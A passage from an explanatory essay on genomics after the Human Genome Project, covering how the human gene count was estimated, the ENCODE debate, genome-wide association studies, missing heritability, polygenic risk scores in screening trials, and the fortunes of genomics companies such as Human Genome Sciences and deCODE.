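The figure of 80,000 came instead from CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the letters C and G occur side by side unusually often. Many genes have one near their start. Francisco Antequera and Adrian Bird estimated that the genome had 45,000 islands and that 56 percent of genes had one, which gives 80,000 genes. Incyte, a company that sold access to its gene database, used a similar method to predict more than 140,000. Both results depend on every island marking a separate gene, but on chromosome 22, some islands belonged to repeats or defunct genes, and some genes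 had more than one island.

Other teams counted expressed fragments. When a cell uses a gene, it first makes an RNA copy of it. Researchers collected these copies from many tissues and read a short piece of each, called an expressed sequence tag. By 2000 they had more than a million tags, which software grouped into clusters wherever they overlapped. Tags from opposite ends of one gene do not overlap, however, so a gene can produce several clusters. To allow for this, researchers compared the clusters with a sample of known genes. If there are N₁ known genes and N₂ clusters, and M₂ of the clusters match a known gene, the total number of genes is

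G = N₁ × N₂ / M₂.

Suppose that 1,000 known genes match 2,500 out of 100,000 clusters. The known genes then account for 2.5 percent of the clusters, so there should be 40,000 genes in all. Genes that produce several clusters have little effect on this estimate, because they raise N₂ and M₂ together. Contamination distorts it more, because the stray DNA and half-processed RNA in the samples form clusters that match no known gene. Another 50,000 such clusters would increase N₂ to 150,000, leave M₂ unchanged and raise the estimate to 60,000.

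Two teams removed as much contamination as they could, but one estimated 35,000 genes and the other 120,000. Dunham suspected that the team with the higher estimate, which used a different calculation, had not allowed for clusters that came from the same gene but did not overlap.

Hugues Roest Crollius and his colleagues in France did not use tags, and instead compared the human genome with that of a pufferfish. The two lineages separated more than 400 million years ago, long enough for most DNA without a function to change beyond recognition, so any stretch that still matches is probably part of a gene. The group searched 42.4 percent of the human genome and found 42,066 matches, which implies about 99,000 in the whole genome. About 89 percent of the matches fell in working genes rather than defunct ones, and known genes contained an average of 2.58 to 3.18 matches each. These figures give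 an estimate of 28,000 to 34,000 genes.

### GeneSweep

Roest Crollius presented this work in May 2000 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Ewan Birney, a British bioinformatician in the audience, remembers thinking "This guy's mad!" Birney then went round the meeting with a notebook and asked people to bet on the number of protein-coding genes. The stake rose from $1 at the start to $20 by 2003.

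Many scientists bet high because the sequence of the roundworm *C. elegans* had shown in 1998 that an animal with about a thousand cells has about 19,000 genes. Birney recalls the reasoning as "We've got to have more than a worm!" John Quackenbush, one of the team that had estimated 120,000, bet on 118,253 and said the number was "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong".

In May 2003 the bets averaged 61,170 and ranged from 27,462 to 153,478, according to UCT News' *Gene fever sweeping the world* (2003). Ledbetter and Utz count more than 460 bets, some of them above 200,000. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle won with a bet of 25,947 and received half of the $1,200 pot. The official count at the time was 24,847, and her bet was a third higher than today's count. Her group had struggled for a long time to sequence one gene that turned out to be 1.8 million letters long. She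 then looked for other big genes and concluded that the average gene was longer than people assumed, so there might be fewer of them.

### Counting from the sequence

In February 2001 the public consortium estimated that humans have 30,000 to 40,000 genes, according to the Sanger Institute's *Human Genome Project shows the wonder and the mystery of humankind* (2001). Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome*, reported strong evidence for 26,588 protein-coding transcripts and weak evidence for about 12,000 more genes. In October 2004 the consortium lowered its estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000, which NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004) called "a surprisingly low number for our species".

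The 2001 figure was too high mainly because the draft sequence had gaps, and where a gap fell inside a gene, the software often listed the pieces as separate genes. The consortium had allowed for this, but not enough. It had assumed that each newly predicted gene appeared in its list 1.4 times on average and each known gene only once. The finished sequence showed that the averages were 1.7 for predicted genes and 1.3 for known ones. This correction alone lowered the estimate from about 31,000 genes to about 24,000.

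The high estimates of 2000 and the lower one of 2001 both counted parts of genes as whole genes. Contamination also inflated the high estimates, as did the different RNA copies that a single gene can produce and pseudogenes, which are defunct copies of genes that can be mistaken for working ones. GENCODE now lists 14,702 pseudogenes.

Evidence for a low number was available before the White House ceremony. Dunham's group had spent months searching chromosome 22 for genes it had missed. It added 440 exons (the pieces of a gene that remain in the finished RNA) but only 17 new genes, and found that some of what it had counted as separate genes were parts of the same gene. Dunham wrote that he could not see where 100,000 genes would come from, and asked readers to bet $5 on 40,000 for him.

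The number of protein-coding genes is still not quite settled. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, compared the three main catalogues. All three list the same 19,268 protein-coding genes, but another 2,603 are listed as coding in only one or two of the catalogues. The researchers suspect that as many as 3,000 of the listed genes should not be there. Some genes may also be missing. *An expanded reference catalog of translated open reading frames for biomedical research* lists 28,359 sequences outside the standard catalogues that cells appear to translate into protein. For 10,127 of them, the evidence of translation is as good as for ordinary genes, though this does not establish that the products do anything useful.

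### How 20,000 genes make a human

The worm comparison misled people because the number of genes is a poor measure of how complicated an animal is. One reason is alternative splicing. The coding part of a human gene is split into pieces called exons, which are separated by long stretches called introns. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, cuts out the introns and joins the exons. It can make a different protein from the same gene by leaving out an exon or cutting at a different point. In 2001 the consortium found an average of 2.6 versions of the RNA for each gene it examined on chromosome 22, about twice the figure for the worm. GENCODE now lists 172,117 distinct protein sequences, and 16,058 genes with more than one.

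Researchers dispute how much alternative splicing adds to human biology, because cells also make splicing mistakes. *Ensembl 2026* reports that new sequencing methods added about 121,000 protein-coding transcripts (RNA versions of genes) to the human gene set in one release. But Maquedano and colleagues note that natural selection preserves the exons in a gene's main version but generally not those found only in alternative versions. If most alternative versions made useful proteins, selection should have preserved their exons too.

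Gene regulation is probably the larger part of the answer. A nerve cell and a liver cell contain the same genes but use different ones. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA sequences, near a gene or far from it, and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies that gene. Ten genes that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations. *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of regulatory elements in the genome in the hundreds of thousands. Most variants that researchers later linked to common diseases lie outside the coding parts of genes and typically have small effects.

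Some genes produce RNA that does a job itself and is never translated into protein. A few of these RNAs, including those that help build proteins, were known long before 2000. Some of these genes cause disease when faulty, including RNU4ATAC, whose RNA the cell needs for splicing. There is no agreed count of such genes. GENCODE lists 35,885 genes for long non-coding RNAs, while RNAcentral (2025), a database that merges many collections, has 103,814 human entries for non-coding RNA of all kinds. Amaral and colleagues would call a stretch of DNA a gene only if its RNA has a discernible function, and most of the RNAs in the catalogues have no known function. Laurence Moran, a biochemist at the University of Toronto who writes the blog Sandwalk (2025), objects when papers cite GENCODE's total as settled.

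### ENCODE and the 80 percent

NHGRI started the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, or ENCODE, in 2003 to find every functional part of the genome. In September 2012 the project published about 30 papers at once. The main one, in *Nature*, assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome. Many newspapers reported that this discredited the idea of "junk DNA", the old name for DNA that does nothing for the organism.

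The result depended on a generous definition. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, in at least one of the 147 cell types studied, it was copied into RNA, had a protein attached to it, or carried certain chemical marks. Introns qualified because cells copy them into RNA before cutting them out.

Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, and his colleagues replied in 2013 that DNA can be active without having a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. They tested for function by looking for signs of natural selection, which removes harmful changes to DNA that matters and so keeps it similar in related species. By that measure, most estimates of the functional share of the genome fall between about 5 and 11 percent. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, proposed a control experiment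 in which researchers would put random DNA into cells and run ENCODE's tests on it. He expected much of it to pass, because the short sequences that transcription factors recognise often occur by chance.

ENCODE's defenders answered that comparisons between species miss functions that are weak or that evolved recently. That is a fair point about some regulatory DNA, but it is hard to see how it could explain the gap between about a tenth of the genome and four-fifths. Birney, who organised GeneSweep and led ENCODE's analysis, wrote on his blog on the day of publication that he had at first wanted to give a conservative figure of 20 percent alongside the 80. Moran, who sides with the critics, writes on Sandwalk (2026) that the related argument over how many non-coding RNAs have a function is still going on.

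### A task of unknown size

The Human Genome Project began with two central goals, to analyse the structure of human DNA and to locate all the genes. According to Amaral and colleagues, the first gap-free sequence met the first goal, but the second has proved "far more complicated than originally anticipated". Doctors depend on the catalogue of genes, which is still unfinished. Amaral and colleagues cite the case of a child with seizures whose genetic test was at first negative because the catalogue lacked some exons of a gene called CDKL5. The cause was found only when the genome was read again after curators had added those exons. Even the closely studied gene BRCA1 has more than 34,000 recorded variants, of which the database they cite labels 2,228 as harmful.

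The medical forecasts suffered because nobody in 2000 knew how much there was to interpret besides the genes, or how long that would take. The overestimated gene count did not by itself make the forecasts wrong, since fewer genes should, if anything, have meant less work.

The number of genes was much easier to forecast than the functional share of the genome. Everyone in GeneSweep was betting on the same quantity, though Birney had to keep adding footnotes about what counted as a gene, and the sequence provided direct evidence of the answer. Birney says that scientists without data "revert to gossip and speculation", but that their estimates sharpen very quickly once they have some. Estimates of the number of genes did so within about a year. Far more data did not bring agreement on the functional share, because the two sides were measuring different things.

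### Denis Noble's objection

A few biologists think the problem is more basic. Denis Noble is an Oxford physiologist who built the first mathematical model of a beating heart cell in 1960. In the 2026 essay *We've got biology wrong, and that's why the Human Genome Project failed*, Noble, Noble and Bourret argue that the promised cures never arrived because biologists wrongly treated genes as the controllers of the organism. They see genes as tools that the cell uses.

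Their main evidence is the accuracy of DNA copying. In a 2012 experiment by Rebecca Schulman, DNA copied itself by chemistry alone, with about one error in 4,000 base pairs. At that rate, one copy of a human genome would contain about 750,000 errors. Living cells make fewer than one error in 10 billion, because enzymes check and repair the new strand. Noble and colleagues conclude that the cell controls its DNA and not the other way round.

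This is weak support for such a large claim. Schulman's team copied patterns of DNA tiles in a growing crystal, which is not how a cell copies a strand. Biologists have known about repair enzymes for decades, and genes encode them. The accuracy of copying also doesn't explain why Alzheimer's disease is hard to cure. The essay gives 2010 as the deadline for the promised cures for all major diseases, but Collins had forecast mainly tests for that year.

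Noble and Bourret (2026) make a better argument in *How physiology solves the gene-centric impasse*. A statistical link between a variant and a disease does not show what causes the disease, so researchers also need experiments and models at the level of cells and organs. Their example is heart research that helped identify ivabradine, a drug that slows the heartbeat. Noble and Noble (2025) also make an exception for rare diseases that are clearly caused by a fault in one gene.

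Geneticists have mostly answered Noble's broader attack on evolutionary theory, which he has pressed for more than a decade. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary geneticist at the University of Chicago, replied in 2013 that mutations do not arise because an organism needs them, and that the non-genetic changes Noble emphasised usually disappear within a few generations. On medicine, the usual reply is that hardly any geneticist believes genes act alone. A variant linked to a disease suggests where to look for the cause, which laboratory work then has to establish. Korthof (2026), in *A review of 'The Music of Life' by Denis Noble*, finds valuable insights in Noble's 2006 book but judges that his later books go too far.

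The narrower argument fits the record better. In an early article, written when the estimate was still about 40,000 human genes, Noble warned that identifying the genes was far from knowing what each one does. Most geneticists would have agreed with him. The wider claim is hard to reconcile with the new cystic fibrosis drugs, because their developers started from a single gene and then spent years working out how its faulty protein behaves in the cell.

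## Predicting common diseases from genes

A test of one gene can show whether a baby has cystic fibrosis. Heart disease, diabetes and many cancers also run in families, but much less predictably. The medical forecasts of 2000 assumed that a few widespread variants cause much of each common disease, and that each variant has a large enough effect to matter to a single patient. Collins's hypothetical patient John could get precise odds for five diseases from a cheek swab only if this was roughly true.

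Geneticists tested a weaker version of the assumption, the common disease/common variant hypothesis. It also attributes much of the risk of common diseases to common variants, but allows for any number of them. They had good reason to expect this, because all living people descend from a fairly small ancestral population, and most of the differences between any two people are old variants that many others carry. Common variants were also the only kind that researchers could afford to look for in thousands of patients, because finding rare ones generally requires sequencing every patient.

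### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants or more for a statistical link with a trait, so researchers do not have to guess in advance which genes matter. To study a disease, they collect DNA from people who have it and people who do not. A chip reads each person's DNA letters at places where people commonly differ, and a computer checks, one variant at a time, whether either letter is more common in the patients.

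The chip can leave out most variants because people inherit DNA in long blocks. A million well-chosen variants predict their neighbours so well that reading the letters in between adds little, according to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*. Geneticists proposed the method in 1996 but had to wait years for companies to sell suitable chips.

The strength of each link is usually given as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). If p₁ is the risk of disease for people who carry a variant and p₀ is the risk for people who do not, the odds ratio is

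OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

If a disease affects 10 percent of people without a particular variant, their odds of the disease are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.2 means that carriers' odds are 1.2 times as high, or 0.133, which corresponds to a risk of 0.133 / 1.133, or about 11.8 percent. Of 1,000 carriers, about 118 become ill instead of 100, and about 882 stay well.

Effects this small are hard to tell from chance. Researchers commonly accept a 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm in a single test, but at that rate a million tests would produce about 50,000. The usual threshold for a GWAS is therefore 0.05 divided by a million, according to *Using omics approaches to understand pulmonary diseases*. Chance alone would produce a link that strong fewer than 5 times in 100 million tests.

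In 2005, one of the first successful studies compared only 96 patients with 50 healthy people and found a variant with a large effect on age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. This result turned out to be an exception. Two years later, the British study found 24 regions of the genome with mostly modest effects. It compared about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases, including type 2 diabetes, coronary artery disease and bipolar disorder, with a shared group of about 3,000 other people. According to *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, those samples were large enough to detect odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.7.

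A study of that size would usually have missed variants with weaker effects. For example, if 30 percent of the chromosomes in healthy people carry a variant with an odds ratio of 1.2, about 34 percent of the chromosomes in patients will carry it, and the study has only about a one in ten chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. For this reason, Iles (2008) judged in *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us* that the common-variant hypothesis was still undecided.

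Larger studies showed that common variants do contribute to common diseases, as the common disease-common variant hypothesis predicted, but there are thousands of these variants and nearly all have small effects. By April 2018 geneticists had found almost 5,000 common variants with odds ratios below 1.5 and only 111 with odds ratios above 3, according to a meeting summary by NHGRI (2019).

### The missing heritability

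Heritability, the genetic share of the differences in a trait, usually refers to the part that geneticists can explain by adding up the separate effects of variants:

h² = V_A / V_P.

Here V_P is the variance of the trait (a measure of how widely people differ), and V_A is the part of that variance that comes from those added effects.

Researchers can estimate heritability without reading any DNA. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If genes matter, identical twins should be more alike, and doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate:

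h² ≈ 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal).

If height has a correlation of 0.9 in identical twins and 0.5 in fraternal twins, its heritability is about 0.8. This means that genetic differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in height across the population, not 80 percent of any one person's height. Heritability would fall if children's diets became more unequal.

Twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80 percent. Yet the first three GWAS of height, which together included more than 50,000 people, found 54 places in the genome that explained only about 5 percent of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. A 2010 study of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180 places. These explained about 10 percent of the variation, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

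Common variants explained diseases no better. For most diseases, they accounted for less than a tenth of the genetic variation, according to *Decoding 'Unnecessary Complexity'*. In 2009 Teri Manolio and colleagues reviewed the unexplained share, known as "missing heritability", in *Nature*.

*Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists the main explanations geneticists proposed. Many more common variants might exist, each with an effect too weak to detect. The chips might be missing rare variants or large rearrangements of DNA. Genes might affect each other, or act differently in different environments. Or the family studies might have overestimated heritability.

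The answer affected how doctors could use genetic tests. If a few rare but strong variants accounted for the gap, doctors could test for them and warn the carriers, much as they do with BRCA1. If thousands of weak variants accounted for it, each would change a person's risk only slightly, and a useful test would have to combine their effects.

### Adding up the variants

A polygenic score does this addition. For each variant, x is the number of copies of the riskier letter that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is a weight, usually the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The score is

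S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ.

Adding the logarithms of odds ratios is the same as multiplying the odds ratios. Five extra copies of variants that each have an odds ratio of 1.2 therefore multiply a person's odds of disease by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

*Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women* (Paynter, Chasman and colleagues, 2010) compared an early genetic score with the risk information doctors already had. The researchers took the variants that GWAS had linked to cardiovascular disease or to a risk factor such as cholesterol, and dropped those that largely duplicated others, leaving 101. The published estimates of the variants' effects were too uncertain to use as weights, so each woman's score was the number of copies of the risk variants she carried. The researchers followed 19,313 initially healthy white women for a median of 12.3 years,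 during which 777 had a heart attack or stroke, needed a procedure to reopen an artery, or died of cardiovascular disease.

The scores ranged from 73 to 125. Over ten years, 3 percent of the women in the lowest third fell ill, compared with 3.7 percent in the highest third. Each extra copy raised the risk by about 2 percent, so a woman with 13 more copies than average, which would put her in the top 2 or 3 percent, would have a risk only about 30 percent above average. The effect disappeared when Paynter and colleagues adjusted for blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and the other factors that doctors routinely check.

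Asking about family history costs nothing, and it predicted disease better than the 101 variants did. Women with a parent who had a heart attack before age 60 had a 45 percent higher risk than other women, and family history still predicted disease after the same adjustment. One likely reason is that a parent's heart attack reflects shared habits as well as all the variants that run in the family, including undiscovered ones.

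Scores have improved since then. Some now include millions of variants, according to *Polygenic Risk Score*, a review of their use in heart disease. In the German study *Risk prediction for coronary heart disease by a genetic risk score*, the score still predicted heart disease after researchers allowed for the usual risk factors and for calcium in the arteries, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the distance from the average person to someone in the top sixth, raised the risk by 18 percent, and there was no clear effect in women.

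### Finding the heritability

In 2010, Jian Yang, Peter Visscher and their colleagues took the first big step toward closing the gap. They compared thousands of unrelated people in pairs, rather than looking for individual variants, and measured whether pairs who shared slightly more DNA were also slightly more alike in height. They estimated that common variants together accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in height, although nobody had yet identified most of those variants. As Visscher told the NHGRI meeting, most of the heritability was undetected rather than missing, because the individual effects were too small to pass the strict threshold.

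If he was right, bigger studies would find the variants. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and found 12,111 variants in segments that cover about 21 percent of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these variants explain 40 percent of the variation in height, which is nearly all that common variants can explain.

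| Year | People studied | Variants or regions found | Share of variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | More than 50,000 | 54 | About 5 percent |
| 2010 | More than 180,000 | 180 | About 10 percent |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40 percent (European ancestry) |

Height is the easiest case for genetic prediction because it is highly heritable and easy to measure. No genetic study of a disease has been as large as the largest study of height.

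Common variants left a good part of the heritability of height unexplained, and genotyping chips measure rare variants poorly. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used whole genomes instead in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, published online in November 2025. They estimated the heritability of 34 traits from about 40 million variants in 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in UK Biobank. They then compared the results with estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database.

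On average, the genomes accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, the estimates from genomes and from relatives were too close to tell apart. In 2010 Collins had correctly predicted that much of the missing heritability would probably be found.

Like Yang's result, the 88 percent is a total for all the variants together. Wainschtein and colleagues also ran a GWAS on each trait to locate individual variants. They found 12,129 links between variants and traits, but these accounted on average for only 31 percent of the common-variant heritability and 11 percent of the rare-variant heritability, or about a quarter overall. A typical common variant they located explained 0.023 percent of the variation in its trait.

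The evidence is weaker for diseases. Only four of the 34 traits are medical diagnoses, and most of the others are measurements such as height, blood counts and cholesterol. For most of the common diseases it examined, the team's estimate of rare variants' contribution was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Both sides of the argument about how much genes matter accept the study's result but disagree about what it means, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. One camp can say that nearly all the heritability measured in families was real, and the other that there was less of it than twin studies had often suggested. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* compares three recent methods, all of which put the average heritability of the traits studied at around 30 percent. The second camp's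 point matters more for predicting disease, because a score that adds up variants cannot capture the other 70 percent.

### Limits on prediction for one person

Heritability sets a ceiling on how well any genetic score can predict, as Ge, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Phenome-wide heritability analysis of the UK Biobank*, point out. A standard model shows how low that ceiling is. It treats the tendency to develop a disease as a quantity called liability, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that people become ill if their liability exceeds a threshold t. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in liability, and a person's score places them s units above the average, their risk is

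risk = 1 − Φ[(t − s) / √(1 − R²)],

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

John's doctor gave him a 70 percent lifetime chance of coronary artery disease, 2.5 times the average, which makes the average 28 percent. Wainschtein and colleagues estimate the heritability of chronic ischaemic heart disease, essentially the same illness, at about 23 percent. In the model, if a score captured all of that heritability, about 1 person in 70 would have a predicted risk as high as John's. If it captured half, about 1 in 1,400 would. These figures are rough because the model is simple and heritability varies between populations, but they suggest that only unusual people could get a forecast like John's, whereas Collins presented him as an ordinary patient.

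Scores also predict less accurately in people whose ancestors were not European. The 12,111 height variants explain 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10 to 20 percent in others. The biology seems to be much the same, because Yengo and colleagues found similar effects in all the groups they compared. But a GWAS often picks out a marker that lies near the variant responsible and tends to be inherited with it. How often the two occur together differs between populations, as does the frequency of the variants themselves, so a marker that predicts height well in Britain may predict it poorly in Nigeria.

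More data from other populations should reduce this problem. About three-quarters of the participants in the height study had mainly European ancestry, and 1.4 percent had mainly South Asian ancestry. Wainschtein and colleagues left out the other groups in UK Biobank because each had fewer than 12,000 people, too few to study rare variants. There has been some progress on particular diseases. UChicago Medicine's *New genetic tools offer more accurate breast cancer prediction* (2026) describes a score that significantly improved prediction for women of African ancestry.

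### Whether people act on the results

Even an accurate forecast of heart disease or lung cancer does little good unless someone acts on it. John gave up smoking after his test. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, looked for evidence that real people would do the same. They searched 10,515 abstracts and found 18 trials that compared people given a DNA-based estimate of their risk with people given either no estimate or one that did not use DNA. Joyner and Paneth later cited this meta-analysis against the Shattuck Lecture.

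Six of the trials, with 2,663 participants, measured whether smokers quit. Those who received a genetic result were slightly less likely to quit, with an odds ratio of 0.92, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Physical activity did not change. Diet improved slightly, at the edge of statistical significance. Receiving a genetic result did not make people noticeably more anxious or depressed, although few trials measured this.

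One of the reviewers, Theresa Marteau, had joined Neil Holtzman in disputing the genetic revolution in 2000, so the conclusion suited a view she already held. But the team followed the methods of Cochrane, a network known for strict medical reviews, and acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on participants' own reports of their habits. Many were also too small to detect a modest effect. One trial with a more encouraging result had also given the tested smokers telephone counselling, which may explain the result.

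Patients seem more willing to accept medical help than to change their habits. Hollands and colleagues mention earlier studies of families with breast, ovarian or bowel cancer, in which carriers of harmful variants were more likely to have screening or preventive surgery. Those studies were not randomised, and the one large, well-run trial of bowel screening in the review found no effect. Still, the reviewers thought DNA tests might help doctors decide whom to screen or treat.

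### Scores in cancer screening

Cancer screening is now the strongest case for using polygenic scores in medicine. Screening everyone of the same age equally often wastes effort on people at low risk and can miss cancers in people at high risk. A score costs little once a laboratory has a person's DNA, and it never changes. Doctors could use it to decide when to start screening each patient and how often to repeat it, and patients would only need to attend their appointments.

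*Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2025) reports BARCODE1, a British study of men aged 55 to 69. Researchers calculated scores for 6,393 men from 130 genetic variants in DNA from their saliva. They offered the top tenth a magnetic resonance scan and a biopsy, whatever their level of PSA, the blood protein that doctors normally test first. Of the 468 men who accepted, 187 had prostate cancer, and 103 of these had cancer that warranted treatment. The usual British procedure, which relies on a high PSA level and a suspicious scan, would have missed 74 of the 103.

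BARCODE1 had no comparison group of men with average scores who also had biopsies. Biopsies find a good deal of cancer in men of this age, so it is unclear how many of the extra cancers were found because of the score and how many simply because the men had biopsies. The other 84 men learned that they had a cancer for which treatment was not indicated, and some of them might have been better off not knowing. The study also cannot show whether screening by score saves lives.

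Unlike BARCODE1, the WISDOM trial, published in December 2025, had a comparison group. According to Springer Medicine, it randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to either annual mammograms or a schedule based on their own risk. The risk estimate combined a polygenic score, a test for harmful variants in nine genes, and a model that uses age, ethnicity and other clinical information. Some women in the risk-based group had more screening than usual and others less.

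Fitting the schedule to risk did not let more cancers reach an advanced stage, which was the main question. The medical news service epocrates reports 30 cancers at stage IIB or worse per 100,000 women per year with risk-based screening and 48 with annual mammograms. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 40 fewer cancers to 4 more, so risk-based screening was not meaningfully worse and may have been better. It did not reduce the number of biopsies, although that had been one of the hopes for it.

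The University of California, San Francisco, which coordinated the trial, described the result more boldly. Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, wrote that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers, though the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference. Laura Esserman, who led the trial, said that the findings "should transform clinical guidelines". Commentators quoted by Springer Medicine thought the effectiveness of risk-based screening was still uncertain because many women had not followed the recommended schedule.

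WISDOM also tested the polygenic score as one part of a package, so its main result does not show how much the score itself contributed.

Other trials should show more clearly how much the scores add. *Genomic risk model to implement precision prostate cancer screening in clinical care* (2026) describes a model that estimates prostate cancer risk from a polygenic score, family history and genetic ancestry. The model, developed using data from more than 585,000 American veterans, is now being used in a screening trial. Another trial among veterans covers six diseases, including heart disease and type 2 diabetes. TrialX's listing for it, *The Genomic Medicine at VA Study*, calls the effect of polygenic scores on patients' health "contested and understudied".

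For most diseases, the evidence still comes from models. Chuong, Thompson and colleagues (2026) calculated how polygenic scores might improve existing screening programmes for seven diseases, but acknowledge that the scores' clinical value is hard to quantify.

### The companies that sold risk tests

In November 2007, a few months after the British GWAS, deCODE genetics in Iceland and 23andMe in California began selling genetic risk estimates to the public without waiting for such trials. Customers sent in saliva or cheek cells, and the companies analyzed the DNA with the same kind of chip that researchers used, then calculated each customer's risks from published odds ratios.

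Neither business lasted in its original form. DeCODE filed for bankruptcy in November 2009 and carried on under new owners. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop selling its kits because of doubts about their accuracy and usefulness, but by October 2015 the company had resumed selling some health-related services, according to Hollands and colleagues. Millions of people bought its kits, many to learn about their ancestry, but customers have little reason to buy a second one. The company went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, never made an annual profit, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That July a non-profit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought it for $305 million.

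By then, deCODE had found a better use for its genetic and medical records of Icelanders, which could help drug companies choose targets. The drug company Amgen wanted those records and bought deCODE for $415 million in December 2012. It soon stopped selling the risk tests.

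## Genomics companies and the search for new drugs

Since the early 1990s, genomics companies had been selling drug makers the kind of information that Amgen later got when it bought deCODE. Around 2000, investors thought this information would soon lead to many new drugs, and some analysts thought it would make each one much cheaper to develop.

### Selling genes

Human Genome Sciences opened in Maryland in 1992 under William Haseltine, a former Harvard AIDS researcher. Its machines read expressed sequence tags, the fragments that other teams used to estimate the number of human genes. With these, the company could catalogue genes years before anyone had the genome sequence.

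The drug maker SmithKline Beecham soon agreed to pay $125 million for exclusive rights to search the catalogue for leads on small-molecule drugs, the kind taken as pills. According to MIT Technology Review, the deal astonished an industry whose investors were used to waiting more than ten years for a drug, because it meant a company could earn steady income from data. Incyte built a gene database and sold subscriptions, and Celera later planned to do the same with the whole genome. In a 1998 deal worth up to $465 million, Millennium Pharmaceuticals of Massachusetts promised to supply the German company Bayer with 225 drug targets over five years.

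Human Genome Sciences had kept the rights to protein drugs, and Haseltine expected these to arrive quickly. Because the proteins occur naturally in the body, they were presumably not toxic, and he thought they would get through trials and past regulators sooner than ordinary chemicals. In the spring of 1999 the company opened a $42 million factory. MIT Technology Review's *When Genes Come True* (1999) said the first batch of drugs from genomics was "on the way". Duncan's *The great DNA letdown* (2010) said that Celera, Millennium, Human Genome Sciences and deCODE had promised investors many new drugs and billions of dollars in revenue.

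### The boom in genomics shares

Investors believed the genomics companies' forecasts. Human Genome Sciences raised $1.8 billion between June 1999 and December 2000, according to the biographical entry *Haseltine, William 1944–*. In its annual filing, Human Genome Sciences (2000) valued the shares held by outside investors at about $2.9 billion on 31 January 2000, when it had no drug on the market. In September 2000, a survey at Stanford University counted 161 genomics firms, 64 of them publicly traded.

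Some of this money came from people who had recently made large profits on internet shares. Randall Osborne, who covered the industry for the newsletter BioWorld Financial Watch, wrote that these investors had started moving into genomics about six months before March 2000, when Clinton and Blair called for human genome data to be freely available. The statement left gene patents in place, but it made investors doubt that the companies could keep charging for sequences, and biotechnology shares fell steeply.

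But the fall in March was brief. *The emergence of commercial genomics* (Wiechers, Perin and Cook-Deegan, 2013) followed 470 firms from 1990 to 2004 and found that share prices generally recovered and kept rising until after the White House ceremony in June. The lasting crash came later in 2000, alongside the crash in information technology, and the 15 largest firms lost about four-fifths of their value. Publicly traded genomics firms were together worth more than $84 billion at the peak and $40 billion in 2004.

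Most of the firms were still unprofitable in 2004, when the publicly traded ones lost a combined $2.5 billion on revenues of about $6.3 billion. But they had increased their spending on research every year, even during the crash, so a shortage of money does not explain why their drugs were late.

### What became of the companies

The first protein drugs from Human Genome Sciences were disappointing. In 2004 the company dropped one of them, repifermin, a growth factor meant to heal wounds, because it had not worked in trials.

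The company's main success also started in its database. Its scientists noticed a gene that resembled those for known immune signals, and in 1999 they described the protein it encodes, which they named B lymphocyte stimulator. This protein helps keep the white blood cells that make antibodies alive. In lupus, antibodies attack the patient's own tissues, so the company developed a drug, belimumab, to block the protein. A phase 2 trial missed its main goals. The company then limited phase 3 to patients with particular antibodies in their blood, and both phase 3 trials succeeded. American regulators approved belimumab in March 2011. It was the first new lupus drug in more than 50 years, but its average benefit was modest.

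GlaxoSmithKline, the successor to SmithKline Beecham, bought Human Genome Sciences in 2012 for about $3.6 billion. This was less than investors had put into the company, as McNamee and Ledley (2013) point out in *Assessing the history and value of Human Genome Sciences*, even though belimumab had a potential market of more than $1 billion. Haseltine was right that a gene database could lead to a drug, but it took longer than he had predicted. Belimumab reached patients 12 years after the company described its target, about as long as any other drug takes.

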